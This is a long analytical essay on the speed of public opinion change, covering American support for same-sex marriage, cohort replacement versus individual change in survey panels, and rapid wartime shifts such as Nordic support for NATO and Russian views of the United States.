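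However, these tests can detect an influence only if it moved one group more than another. If Obama's endorsement or a run of television programmes had shifted everyone by the same amount, the effect would be included in the term for each wave, and so would be part of the nine points.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who becomes more accepting may then hear that a cousin is gay, or may leave a church over its teaching. Lee and Mutz ran a second model that allowed for this, and their main findings held up. Of the three factors, education is the least likely to have this problem, since few people get a degree because they have changed their minds about same-sex marriage.

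### Marijuana and interracial marriage

Rosenfeld focuses on causes specific to gay people because support for gay rights rose faster than other opinions changed. The size of the difference depends on the years and the measure used.

| Opinion | First reading | Last reading | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage (GSS) | 11.6% in 1988 | 59.2% in 2016 | 1.7 |
| Same-sex marriage (Gallup, fastest long stretch) | 40% in 2009 | 67% in 2018 | 3.0 |
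| Legal marijuana (GSS, recent rise) | 36% in 2006 | 65% in 2018 | 2.4 |
| Marriage between Black and white people (Gallup) | 4% in 1958 | 94% in 2021 | 1.4 |

Measured from 1988, when the marriage series starts, support for legal marijuana rose very slightly faster than support for same-sex marriage, at 0.068 a year on the log-odds scale compared with 0.066. That starting point leaves out most of the 1980s decline in support for marijuana. The marriage question has no readings before 1988, and because disapproval of gay sex was rising until 1991, a series that began in the 1970s might well have shown a slower average change.

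Approval of interracial marriage rose by 90 points in Gallup's polls, about twice as much as approval of same-sex marriage has, but the rise took 63 years and Gallup reworded the question during that time. The GSS instead asks how people would feel about a close relative marrying someone of another race, and the most common answer is "neither favour nor oppose". If neutral answers are excluded, several of these questions show a bigger total change than same-sex marriage does. A few civil-rights opinions also changed faster than opinion on same-sex marriage, but for shorter periods. Between 1964 and 1976, for example, Americans turned against the idea that white people had a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods.

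Same-sex marriage is one of a handful of issues on which opinion has changed very fast, and its exact rank among them matters little. Marijuana complicates Rosenfeld's reasoning, because views on it have changed about as fast since 1988, and relatives coming out as gay can't explain that change. A broader loosening of attitudes may have been behind both changes, but Fernández and colleagues examined whether approval of same-sex relationships had risen as part of a general shift on civil liberties and concluded that it had not.

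### The decline since 2023

National support in Gallup's polling has fallen six points since 2023, to 65% in 2026. Among Republicans the drop began earlier and is much steeper. Their support was 55% in 2021 and 2022, 49% in 2023 according to Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High*, then 46%, 41% and, in 2026, 37%. TheyLost 18 points in four years, or 4.5 points a year. This returns Republican support to its 2015 level, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*. On these figures, the earlier 18-point rise took six years, two years longer than the fall.

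Gallup interviews only about 300 Republicans in each of these polls, so the size of the fall is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The fall is almost certainly real, but it may not have been faster than the rise.

A much larger survey shows an overall decline similar to Gallup's, but no sign of a collapse among Republicans. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a polling organisation, interviewed more than 22,000 adults in 2025. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) puts national support at 53% in 2015, 69% in 2022 and 65% in 2025. Among Republicans, PRRI found 49% support in 2025, compared with Gallup's 41%. PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* had reported 50% the year before.

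PRRI also finds declines in other groups. Support among independents was four points below its 2022 peak, and support among people under 30 was 67%, down from 71% in 2015. Over the same period, support among those aged 65 and over rose from 41% to 61%. Because the age gap has narrowed, younger generations replacing older ones will add less to support than it used to. In Gallup's polls, support among independents fell from 76% in 2025 to 67% in 2026, though much of a one-year change in a group that size could be due to chance.

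Some of the decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls might come from people changing party. If supporters of same-sex marriage stop calling themselves Republicans, or opponents start doing so, support among Republicans falls without anyone changing their mind about marriage. Distinguishing this from changes of opinion would require a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly.

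Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes, and Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor there, told Axios that the 2024 election campaign could have played a part. The campaign can't be the whole reason, because Republican support had already dropped six points by May 2023. Republicans are also unlikely to know fewer gay people now, because *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports more than 800,000 married same-sex couples by 2025. If Gallup is right about Republicans, personal contact does not make a change in opinion permanent.

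National support has so far fallen by six points after rising by 44. It has fallen about as fast as it rose on average from 1996 to its peak, and more slowly than it rose from 2009 to 2018. At two points a year, support would fall to 50% in another seven or eight years, but earlier declines did not last that long. Gallup's figure also fell six points between 2007 and 2008, from 46% to 40%, but had risen to 53% by 2013.

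The polls therefore show that a long-run change in opinion can reverse at a similar pace, but not yet that a change this large can be undone. Among Republicans, support for same-sex marriage has lost all it gained after 2015 in Gallup's polls, but in PRRI's it is still 15 points higher than it was that year.

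## Whether people change their minds or generations replace one another

In Lee and Mutz's panel, individuals changed their minds about same-sex marriage. But national support can also rise through *generational replacement*, when the adults who die each year are less supportive than the young people who turn 18, even if nobody changes their mind. *Change within generations* is a shift over time in the average view of people born in the same years. The distinction matters for judging what persuasion could achieve, because replacement changes national support even without persuasion.

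### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people take their place. If 70% of the newcomers favour a policy, compared with 30% of the people who died, replacement alone raises national support by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points a year. The general formula is

$$\text{yearly change} = r(e - l) + (1 - r)w$$

where *r* is the share of adults who leave and make way for newcomers, *e* is support among those entering, *l* is support among those leaving, and *w* is the average change among everyone who stays. In the example *w* is zero. If the people who stayed also became one point more favourable, the total would rise by about 1.8 points.

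The 2% annual turnover is an assumption, and probably a little high. In a population of constant size, it implies that people spend 50 years as adults. If they spend 60, turnover is 1.7% a year.

Annual turnover of 2% could raise support by at most two points a year, and only if every newcomer favoured the policy and everyone who died had opposed it. Real gaps between generations are much smaller. In Pew polls cited by The Society Pages' *same sex different attitudes*, 51% of Millennials (born after 1980) and 17% of the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945) supported same-sex marriage in 2003. The gap was 34 points then and 39 points in 2013, enough for replacement to add 0.7 or 0.8 points a year. Gallup's figure rose by three points a year between 2009 and 2018, so most of that rise must have come from people changing their minds. Pew's polls show this more directly, with support rising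 over the ten years by 14 points in the Silent Generation and 19 among Millennials, though some Millennials in the 2013 poll had been too young for the 2003 one.

For a typical opinion, however, generational replacement could account for all the change. The median General Social Survey question moves by 0.24 percentage points a year. If 2% of the population is replaced each year, a gap of only 12 points between newcomers and the people they replace would produce that change.

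Generational replacement also shifts opinion more slowly as generations converge. The gap between PRRI's youngest and oldest age groups on same-sex marriage shrank from 30 points in 2015 to six in 2025. If those groups are similar to the people entering and leaving the adult population, replacement added about 0.6 points a year to support in 2015 and about 0.1 in 2025.

### Separating the two in survey data

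Repeated cross-sectional surveys sample different people each time, but researchers can still use them to track a generation. For example, the people born in 1950 who answered the GSS in 1980 and those who answered it in 2010 are two samples of the same group.

Researchers usually divide a trend into change within generations and replacement of one generation by another using a method that the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published in 1989. It fits one equation to all the survey answers, with survey year and birth year as predictors. The coefficient on survey year shows how much support rises each year among people born in the same year, and multiplying it by the length of the period gives the change within generations. The coefficient on birth year shows how much more supportive people are than those born a year earlier, and multiplying it by the rise in the adult population's average birth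 year gives the contribution of replacement.

*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) separates the effects of people changing their minds and generational replacement on answers to the GSS question about sex between two adults of the same sex. It counts only "not wrong at all" as approval, which rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Among people born in the same year, approval rose by 0.60 percentage points a year, or 27 points over the 45 years. Approval was also 0.42 points higher for each later birth year, and the average birth year rose by about 41 years, so generational replacement added another 17 points.

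The totals hide large differences between periods.

| Period | Total change in approval (points) | Change within generations | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 (−0.26 a year) | +4.8 (+0.27 a year) |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 (+0.87 a year) | +4.9 (+0.45 a year) |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 (+1.31 a year) | +8.2 (+0.51 a year) |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 (+0.60 a year) | +17.4 (+0.39 a year) |

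The two parts don't add up exactly to the total, because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not straight.

Approval barely moved before 1991 because the generations entering adulthood were more approving while existing generations were becoming less so, and the two changes cancelled out. After 1991, both changes went in the same direction.

Replacement kept nearly the same pace for 45 years when measured on the log-odds scale. Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimates work out at 0.025 a year before 1991, 0.026 from 1991 to 2002 and 0.023 after that. Replacement appears to speed up in the table mostly because opinion was getting closer to an even split. The overall change was so fast because the change within generations reversed, going from −0.025 a year to +0.046 and then +0.057.

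Results for same-sex marriage itself are similar. In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, Baunach (2011) attributed about two-thirds of the change to shifts in opinion within generations and one-third to younger generations replacing older ones.

These decompositions can't isolate the effect of getting older, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. If people became less tolerant with age, the method would understate the change within generations and overstate replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that ageing explains the decline within generations before 1991. But the same people kept ageing after 1991 and became more approving, so any effect of age must have been weaker than whatever else was changing.

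The estimated effect of generational replacement also reflects more than newer generations' views on this subject. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in the population, including education, religious attendance and political views, their estimate for replacement over the whole period fell by almost half, while their estimate for shifts within generations barely changed.

Replacement seems to matter more for opinion in general than it did for gay rights. In *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, Downey combined 53 GSS questions into an estimate of how many conservative answers a person would give out of 100. The average fell by 16.4 points between 1972 and 2024. Replacement accounted for 11.8 points and people changing their minds for 4.6. The total decline was about 0.3 points a year, close to the mean rate that Rosenfeld found for individual questions, and changed minds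 contributed less than 0.1 points a year. However, opposite movements on different questions cancel out in the average, so views on some questions may have changed much more within generations.

### Two models of how a person answers

A generation's average can stay the same while its members switch in both directions. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes a panel survey that asked the same people in 2006 and again some years later whether they accepted a restrictive definition of marriage. Of those who had rejected it in 2006, 28% accepted it the second time, yet the overall percentages had not changed. Two interviews can't show whether these people changed sides or whether many of them had no firm view and might have given either answer on either occasion.

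Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two models of what might be happening. In the *active updating* model, a person's answer at time *t* is the previous answer plus the effect of anything new:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

Suppose someone doubts that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, and then makes friends with a colleague who is that close to her children. The friendship shifts the person's answer, which stays where it is until something else shifts it again.

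In the *settled dispositions* model, each answer is a fixed personal tendency plus a temporary influence:

$$y_t = U + v_t$$

In this model, people form the tendency *U* by early adulthood. A news story or a good argument can affect what they say on a given day, but not their later answers. If the model is right, the effect of a persuasive message should fade.

A person can have a settled disposition without a strong opinion. Someone who answers almost at random around a fixed average also fits the model, because their answers may change often but the changes don't last.

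### The test with three interviews

When someone answers yes in the first interview and no in the second, the models make different predictions about the third. If people update, the best guess is no, because the latest answer reflects everything that came before it. If people are settled, yes and no are equally likely, because either earlier answer could be the temporary one.

Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

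$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta y_2 + (1 - \varphi)\beta y_1$$

Here *β* measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and *φ* is the weight on the second interview relative to the first. A *φ* of 0.5 means the two interviews count equally, as the settled model predicts. A *φ* closer to 1 is stronger evidence of updating.

They estimated this for 183 items from GSS panels between 2006 and 2014, which interviewed people three times at two-year intervals. The items were mostly opinions, with some behaviour such as churchgoing. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of them, about 40%. Most of the others had a *φ* below 0.6, so people's second answer predicted their third only slightly better than their first did.

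Lasting change was rare, for example, on a question about abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If their underlying opinions had all stayed the same and only their answers varied, about half of them (129) should have repeated the new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, so Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 or so, less than 1% of the sample, as showing lasting change.

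That count is probably about half the true number. Everyone who had changed for good would have repeated their new answer, but the count treats half of them as having repeated it by chance. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would have kept the new answer. Those 37 people would be 1.6% of the sample over two years. Even if they had all moved in the same direction, overall opinion would have shifted by only 0.8 percentage points a year.

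By Kiley and Vaisey's count, no more than 5% of people made a lasting change on any item, and on most items fewer than 1% did. Even if those figures are doubled for the same reason, lasting change is still uncommon.

Updating stood out on all six questions about gay rights. It also stood out on church attendance, party identification and gun ownership, where belonging to a group, making a public commitment or owning an object helps a change last. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest *φ*, but only because the president changed between two of the interviews, so people were judging a different administration.

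Younger and older people differed consistently in how much they updated on only 22 of the 108 items that showed some updating. On most of these, younger people updated more, and on a few, including whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, there was no sign of updating after age 30. But on eight items, older people updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people probably don't think about until it comes up in their own family.

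The test can miss real changes in two ways. Errors in recording or understanding answers look the same as temporary changes, so they push *φ* towards 0.5. The equation's constant, *α*, also absorbs any shift that moves the whole population by the same amount.

The second problem may explain the result for marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on legalisation and concluded that replacement had driven most of the recent change. But according to Hout, support rose by 29 points between 2006 and 2018. At 2% turnover a year, replacement could have added at most 24 points over those 12 years, and only about ten if support among newcomers and leavers differed by a more realistic 40 points. Many people must therefore have changed their minds. If nearly everyone became somewhat more likely to favour legalisation, the test would have shown little or no updating.

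A follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), compared how well versions of the two models fitted all three answers, rather than only how well they predicted the third. It analysed each GSS panel separately, which gave 536 data sets from the same 183 items. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, while neither clearly fitted better in the rest. The updating model was favoured in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to a bar.

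This looks like stronger evidence for settled dispositions than the original 40%, but splitting the panels made the samples smaller, which makes rare changes harder to detect. On 58 items, at least one panel favoured each model. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that lasting change may sometimes have occurred at rates too low for a single panel to detect.

### What longer panels show

Four years is also a short time to look for lasting change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. The model gave each person a starting level and a straight-line trend, so that a slow drift over many years would count as change. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

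In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lersch's model of lasting change fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, and the settled model for 112. But people moved an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that is about 3.5 percentage points a decade, even if everyone moved in the same direction.

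With a long enough panel and a large enough sample, researchers will find some lasting change on almost any question. Edelmann and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much people change instead of debating whether they do. They set aside random fluctuation in people's answers and divided the remaining variation into stable differences between people and change within individuals during the panel. Across 609 items from seven panels, individual change made up 9.4% of this variation on the median item, and the highest share for any item was 26%. In the American data, the share was usually smaller among college graduates than among everyone else.

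This is a good measure of why people differ from one another, but national opinion can move far even when the figure is low. Suppose people's chances of saying yes to a question vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, and everyone's chance rises by ten points during a panel. That would be a large shift in national opinion, yet it would account for only 1% or 2% of the variation, because people differ from each other so much more. The median of 9.4% implies that individuals move more than this, but much of their movement must be in opposite directions.

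### How settled people and fast change fit together

On most questions, few people change their minds for good, and their changes partly cancel out. Generational replacement shifts overall opinion by a fraction of a percentage point a year, which is about as fast as most opinions have moved.

Opinion on gay rights changed much faster because far more people than usual changed their minds, and in the same direction. Kiley and Vaisey point out that during the years their panels covered, leaders of both parties were changing position and the issue was constantly in the news. They argue that the public can pay this much attention to only a few issues at a time, so only a few opinions can change this fast in any period. People could still keep their places relative to one another. Grandparents and their grandchildren could both become more supportive, with the grandparents remaining less supportive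 than the grandchildren.

How easy a subject is to talk about may also affect how opinion on it changes. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Opinions on more sensitive subjects seemed to change more through generational replacement, plausibly because people who avoid a subject seldom hear anything that would change their minds. That would fit the softening of views on gay sex during the debate over gay soldiers.

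A person can therefore hold a settled view for decades and then change it. The Americans who became less accepting of gay sex between 1973 and 1991 were largely the same people who became more accepting afterwards. Someone forecasting in 1991 from the previous 18 years would have expected any rise in approval to come from generational replacement, at about a quarter of a point a year. Over the next 11 years, approval rose by 1.5 points a year, and more than half of the rise came from people who were already adults changing their minds. Vaisey and Kiley likewise warn that their results describe the years they studied, and that settled attitudes can still change permanently if circumstances change.

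## War, foreign enemies and changes within weeks

Views of foreign countries can change as much in a few months as American views of same-sex marriage did in a decade. Some of the fastest changes on record followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Finland and Sweden had stayed out of military alliances, but within weeks of the invasion public support for joining NATO rose sharply in both countries.

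### Finland and Sweden in 2022

The Finnish think tank EVA has asked Finns about NATO membership since 1998, and until 2022 the answers changed little from year to year. In autumn 2021, 26% were in favour of joining, 40% were against and 33% were undecided. *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (Haavisto, 2022) reports that between 4 and 15 March 2022, the second and third weeks of the war, 60% were in favour and 19% were against.

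Most of that 34-point rise probably came within a few weeks. A poll in January had found less than a third in favour of joining NATO, and Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the public broadcaster Yle found 53% between 23 and 25 February. Statista's *Opinion on Finland joining NATO 2022* (2022) reports that Yle asked 1,382 people whether Finland should become a member of the military alliance NATO. BRINK's *Finland’s Support for NATO Soars* gives Yle's next two results as 62% in March and 76% in May, a rise of 23 points from February in about ten weeks.

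The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg surveys people in Sweden every autumn about political proposals. The share calling NATO membership a good idea rose from 29% in 2021 to 64% in 2022. Jansson and Lundin (2024), in *Opinion on NATO*, describe this as the largest year-to-year change the institute has measured.

The wording changed between the two surveys. SOM Institute's *Swedish Trends 1986-2025* (2026) gives the proposal as "Sweden should apply for membership in NATO" up to 2021 and "Sweden should become a member of NATO" from 2022, by which time the country had applied. This may have raised the second figure a little, because some people will back a decision their government has already made. But two commercial pollsters that kept their wording the same also found large rises. Bjereld and Oscarsson (2023), in *Jordskred i svensk Nato-opinion efter Rysslands invasion av Ukraina*,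 report that Kantar Public's figure rose from 35% early in 2022 to 51% at the end of April, and Novus's from 37% to 58% by May.

Many of the new supporters had not been opponents. The share of Swedes calling membership a bad idea fell by 15 points, while the share calling it neither good nor bad fell by 20, from 42% to 22%. In Finland, opposition fell by 21 points and the undecided share by 12. These are net changes, so some opponents may have become undecided while undecided people became supporters. Still, opinion can probably move faster when a third of the public has no firm view.

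Swedish voters shifted towards joining NATO before their leaders did. In November 2021 the defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, promised his Social Democratic party that he would never take part in an application. On 8 March 2022 the prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, argued that applying would further destabilise Europe. By 30 April, 51% of Social Democratic supporters wanted to join, up from 19% early in the year, but the party did not change its position until 15 May. Support among Green voters also rose from 9% to 34%, although their party still opposed membership. In Finland, 48% told EVA in March that they would favour joining even if the country's leaders did not.

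Leaders may still have had some influence. Kantar's figure fell from 49% in early March to 41% around 20 March, about when Andersson gave her warning. It rose again after the Finnish prime minister, Sanna Marin, said on 2 April that Finland had to reconsider its position. An eight-point fall is too large to be chance in samples of 1,000, but the initial shock wearing off could explain it equally well.

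### Russian views of the United States and Ukraine

The Levada Center (2022), an independent Russian pollster, has data going back to 1990 on whether Russians have a good or bad opinion of the United States. The share with a good opinion fell from 67% in December 1998 to 32% in May 1999, as NATO bombed Yugoslavia, and was back at 67% by February 2000. It fell again from 61% in November 2002 to 27% in April 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, and reached 64% that October. The share dropped by 20 points between July and September 2008, when Russia fought a short war with Georgia, and recovered within a year.

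The next fall lasted longer. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the share of Russians with a good opinion of the United States fell from 43% in January to 18% in May. It stayed below 30% until 2017.

Russians' views of Ukraine changed faster than opinion in any of the other cases. Levada Center (2022) found that the share with a good opinion of Ukraine fell 28 points in two months, from 63% in March 2014 to 35% in May (it was 52% in April). The share had earlier risen from 29% in January 2009, during a dispute over gas supplies, to 70% in July 2010.

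Donald Trump's return to the White House brought another swing. The share of Russians with a good opinion of the United States rose from 16% in September 2024 to 48% in August 2025. On a separate question about which countries were most hostile to Russia, the share naming the United States fell from 76% to 40%, according to The Moscow Times' *Most Russians Do Not View U.S. as Top Enemy for First Time* (2025). Good opinions then fell to 34% by the autumn and 20% by March 2026, before recovering slightly to 26% in May. Russia Matters' *Is EU Overtaking US as Russia’s Main Adversary in Eyes of Russians?* suggests that expectations for the August summit between the two countries may have contributed to the reversal.

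State television probably contributed. The Belfer Center notes that over half of Russians rely on state-controlled national channels for news, and that these channels covered Trump more favourably on the Kremlin's orders. But American policy towards Russia was also changing, and the two influences are hard to separate.

Comparing audiences doesn't show whether television led the 2025 warming in Russian opinion of the United States. In Levada Center's *Attitudes towards the USA, EU, Germany, Great Britain, Poland and Ukraine* (2025), 53% of people who trusted television had a bad opinion of the United States, while 52% of those who trusted channels on the messaging app Telegram had a good one. Age explains some of that gap, because 57% of Russians under 25 had a good opinion whatever they watched, and people also choose sources that suit their views. If television led the warming, its audience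 should have warmed earlier or further than everyone else, and testing this would require results for each audience over time.

Opinion of the United States has also worsened in friendlier countries. Gallup (2026) reports that approval of American leadership has fallen further in Ukraine than it once did in Mozambique, where it dropped by an unusually steep 56 points. In Sweden, 40% of people told the SOM Institute in 2025 that their country should not send soldiers to defend the United States if it were attacked, compared with about 3% for Norway. Widmalm and Persson (2026), in *Ur askan i elden*, suggest Trump's presidency as one reason. The institute had never asked this question before, so the Swedish result doesn't show how fast opinion changed.

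### American views of Moscow

Americans turned against the Soviet Union soon after fighting alongside it. A 1945 poll found them generally hopeful about relations between the two countries. An article quoted by Old Magazine Articles reported that within a year of Japan's defeat "almost nobody thought Russia would co-operate with us". That is a journalist's summary and probably overstated, but other polls also show a negative view. In March 1946, 71% of Americans disapproved of Russia's policy in world affairs and 7% approved (Gallup, 2021). *Public Favors Firm Tone With Russia, No Appeasement, National Poll Finds* (Gallup, 1946) linked the reaction to the dispute over Iran, where Soviet troops had stayed past the agreed date. By October 1947, Gallup found that 72% believed Communists would destroy the Christian religion if they could. These polls asked different questions, so they can't be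 used to calculate a rate of change, but they place much of the turn within about a year.

For later decades, Gallup and then the General Social Survey used a single scale, asking people to rate Russia from plus five, for a country they liked very much, to minus five. Smith, in *The Polls*, groups the ratings and finds that 88.5% were unfavourable in October 1953, but only 29.7% in July 1973, after a series of treaties. The unfavourable share had risen to 49% by February 1979, and reached 73% in January 1980, just after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In March 1982 it was 61%.

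After the Soviet Union collapsed, American opinion of Russia continued to follow relations between the two governments. Gallup found that the share of Americans who viewed Russia favourably fell from 63% in early 2003 to 41% in March, after Moscow publicly opposed an invasion of Iraq. Within about a year it had recovered to roughly 60%.

### How the cases compare

| Opinion | Start | End | Time taken | Points a month | How much remained |
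|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: in favour of joining NATO | 26%, autumn 2021 | 60%, March 2022 | About 6 months | About 6 | All of it in 2024 |
| Sweden: joining NATO a good idea | 29%, autumn 2021 | 64%, autumn 2022 | 12 months | 2.9 | Most of it a year later |
| Russia: good opinion of Ukraine | 63%, March 2014 | 35%, May 2014 | 2 months | 14 | All of it a year later |
| Russia: good opinion of the US | 67%, Dec 1998 | 32%, May 1999 | 5 months | 7.0 | None a year later |
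| Russia: good opinion of the US | 61%, Nov 2002 | 27%, April 2003 | 5 months | 6.8 | About a quarter a year later |
| Russia: good opinion of the US | 43%, Jan 2014 | 18%, May 2014 | 4 months | 6.3 | All of it a year later |
| Russia: good opinion of the US | 16%, Sept 2024 | 48%, Aug 2025 | 11 months | 2.9 | About a third after nine months |
| US: unfavourable view of the Soviet Union | 49%, Feb 1979 | 73%, Jan 1980 | 11 months | 2.2 | Half after two years |
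| US: too little spent on defence | 29%, March 1978 | 60%, March 1980 | 24 months | 1.3 | Almost none two years later |
| US: should have stayed out of Vietnam | 22.5%, 1964 | 56.9%, 1972 | 8 years | 0.4 | Not known |

For Finland and Sweden, the last column relies on later surveys that asked different questions. Several Russian rows start near a high reading and end near a low one, which exaggerates the speed of change. But Levada interviews about 1,600 people each time, so changes this large can't be due to chance.

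Sweden's 35-point rise in a year was more than ten times as fast as the growth in support for same-sex marriage during its fastest long stretch. The share calling the Vietnam War a mistake took eight years to rise by a similar amount. Setbacks on the battlefield came over years, whereas Finns learned of the invasion of Ukraine in a day. Opinion on Vietnam changed unevenly, though. On another question Rosenfeld cites, the share calling the war a mistake rose by about 30 points between 1967 and 1971.

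### Rally effects and lasting change

A *rally effect* is a sudden, usually temporary rise in support for a government or its policy during a crisis. Opinion on defence spending seems to fit this pattern. The share of General Social Survey respondents who said the country was spending too little on "the military, armaments and defense" doubled between 1978 and 1980, then halved by 1982. It fell to 15% in 1985, according to NORC, which called the fall from 1980 to 1982 by far the largest shift in the survey's first 14 years.

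But a decline like this doesn't prove that people had calmed down, because the question compares spending with its current level, and the government had started to spend more. Someone who wanted the same military budget throughout could have answered "too little" in 1980 and "about right" in 1982. Smith attributes the fall to publicity about rising budgets. Dislike of the Soviet Union depends less on the size of the budget, and half of its increase lasted through the same two years.

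Whether a change in opinion lasts seems to depend on whether its cause continues. Russian opinion of the United States recovered within a year of the bombing of Yugoslavia and within months of the invasion of Iraq, once the main fighting was over. After 2014 the conflict over Ukraine continued, and Russians remained hostile to the United States. In Finland and Sweden the threat from Russia has also continued, and support for NATO has largely held. Sweden's SOM surveys found 62% with a positive view of NATO in 2022, 55% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. In Finland, support for membership was 73% in spring 2026, down ten points in two years. The University of Helsinki's *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system* links the decline to doubts about the United States, which only about a tenth of Finns expect to defend its allies under the current administration.

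An earlier surge in Sweden fits this pattern less well. Support for applying to join NATO rose from 18% in 2012 to 38% in 2015. The rise began after the head of the armed forces said that the country could hold out for about a week against an attack, and Russia's annexation of Crimea followed. By 2017 support had fallen to 29%, although Russia still held Crimea. Bjereld and Oscarsson note that other crises, such as the arrival of large numbers of refugees, had pushed defence out of the debate. So for a shift in opinion to last, the threat may have to stay in the news as well as continue. In 2022 Sweden also formally applied, with the backing of most parties, which gave people less reason to reconsider.

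Bjereld and Oscarsson compare the NATO shift with Swedish opinion on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Support for nuclear power fell by 15 to 20 points at first, but the SOM survey that autumn found a loss of only six. A poll taken in the first weeks after a shock can therefore overstate the lasting change about threefold. In Finland, by contrast, the early polls understated the lasting change, because support for NATO membership was still rising in May.

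None of this shows that Finns and Swedes would keep supporting NATO if Russia stopped being a threat. Russian opinion recovered after 1999 and 2003, which suggests that a public can return to its old view quickly when the reason for the new one disappears.

### Old values and new facts

As with the Vietnam War, people may have kept their values and applied them to new facts. Someone who always wanted what was safest for Finland could have opposed NATO membership in 2021, for fear of provoking Russia, and supported it in March 2022. If most people were like this, the shift in the polls reflected a change in Russia's behaviour as much as a change in Finns.

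Answers to EVA's other questions suggest that many were. Larros and Metelinen (2023), in *Finns join NATO as one*, report that the share who agreed that membership would be safer than non-alignment, because Finland is next to an unstable Russia, rose from 28% in 2007 to 64% in March 2022 and 83% that autumn. This question is close to asking about support for NATO membership itself, so the two would be expected to move together. It is more telling that 55% agreed in both 2012 and autumn 2022 that Finland must be able to ensure its own security because other countries will not help. The Helsinki researchers likewise find that Finns see NATO as a guarantor of security and not as a community of values.

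Sweden is harder to interpret, since staying out of alliances had become part of the Social Democrats' identity. Yet support for joining NATO rose by 44 points among the party's voters, more than in the country as a whole. The polls can't show whether most of these voters had always seen neutrality as a means to safety or gave up something they valued for its own sake.

A simple calculation shows what a persuader would need to do to produce such a change. Let *b* be the share of people who believe a factual claim, such as that Russia threatens their country. Let *s*₁ be support for a policy among believers and *s*₀ support among everyone else. Total support is then

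$$b\,s_1 + (1 - b)\,s_0$$

If both groups keep their values, *s*₁ and *s*₀ stay the same, and total support changes by the change in *b* times *s*₁ − *s*₀. Suppose 80% of believers and 20% of others want to join NATO. Support would then rise by 34 points only if the belief spread to another 57% of the population. An invasion can spread a belief that far in a week, because people hear the same news from every source they trust and hardly anyone disputes it. Without an invasion, a persuader would have to convince more than half the country of something new while opponents argued the opposite.

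But most Finns learned about the invasion from news reports, and a false report that everyone believes could have the same effect as a true one. Page and Shapiro point out that the public responds to events as the media report them. They list cases in which officials distorted events abroad, including the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident, which the American government used to justify a wider war in Vietnam.

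Public opinion can also change when an old fact gets new publicity. Among Americans who knew about SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, more supported it than opposed it in June 1979, but by early autumn more opposed it. Smith attributes the reversal to publicity about opposition in the Senate and to an uproar over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which had been there for years. Most people had no opinion on the treaty or knew nothing about it, so this is weak evidence about firmly held views.

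In these cases, opinion across whole populations moved by five to ten points a month, which rules out the argument that persuasion can't be fast because people can't change their minds that quickly. But in nearly all of them, something large had happened in the world or a government had great influence over the news, so these speeds are a poor estimate of what arguments could achieve without either. The closest thing to a test of argument alone is the March 2022 dip in Swedish support for joining NATO. If Prime Minister Andersson's warning against joining caused all of it, she moved opinion by eight points, and the effect was gone within about six weeks.

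### Polls where people may be afraid to answer

Levada interviews people in their homes, and the Russian state has registered it as a "foreign agent". Some Russians may well hesitate to tell an interviewer that they like a country their government calls an enemy. Such reluctance distorts a trend most when it changes over time. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread what it considers false information about its armed forces, so fear presumably rose just as opinions were changing.

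The share with a good opinion of the United States fell from 45% in November 2021 to 17% in March 2022. For fear alone to explain this, about six in ten of the people who liked America would have had to start hiding it. That seems unlikely to be the whole story, for three reasons:

- Half of the fall had already happened by the poll of 17 to 21 February, before the invasion and the new law.
- The share who found the question difficult to answer was 13% in February and 11% in March. Frightened people might be expected to avoid the question, and there was no sign of more people doing so.
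- Opinion had fallen just as far in 1999 and 2003, when Russians had much less reason to be afraid of pollsters.

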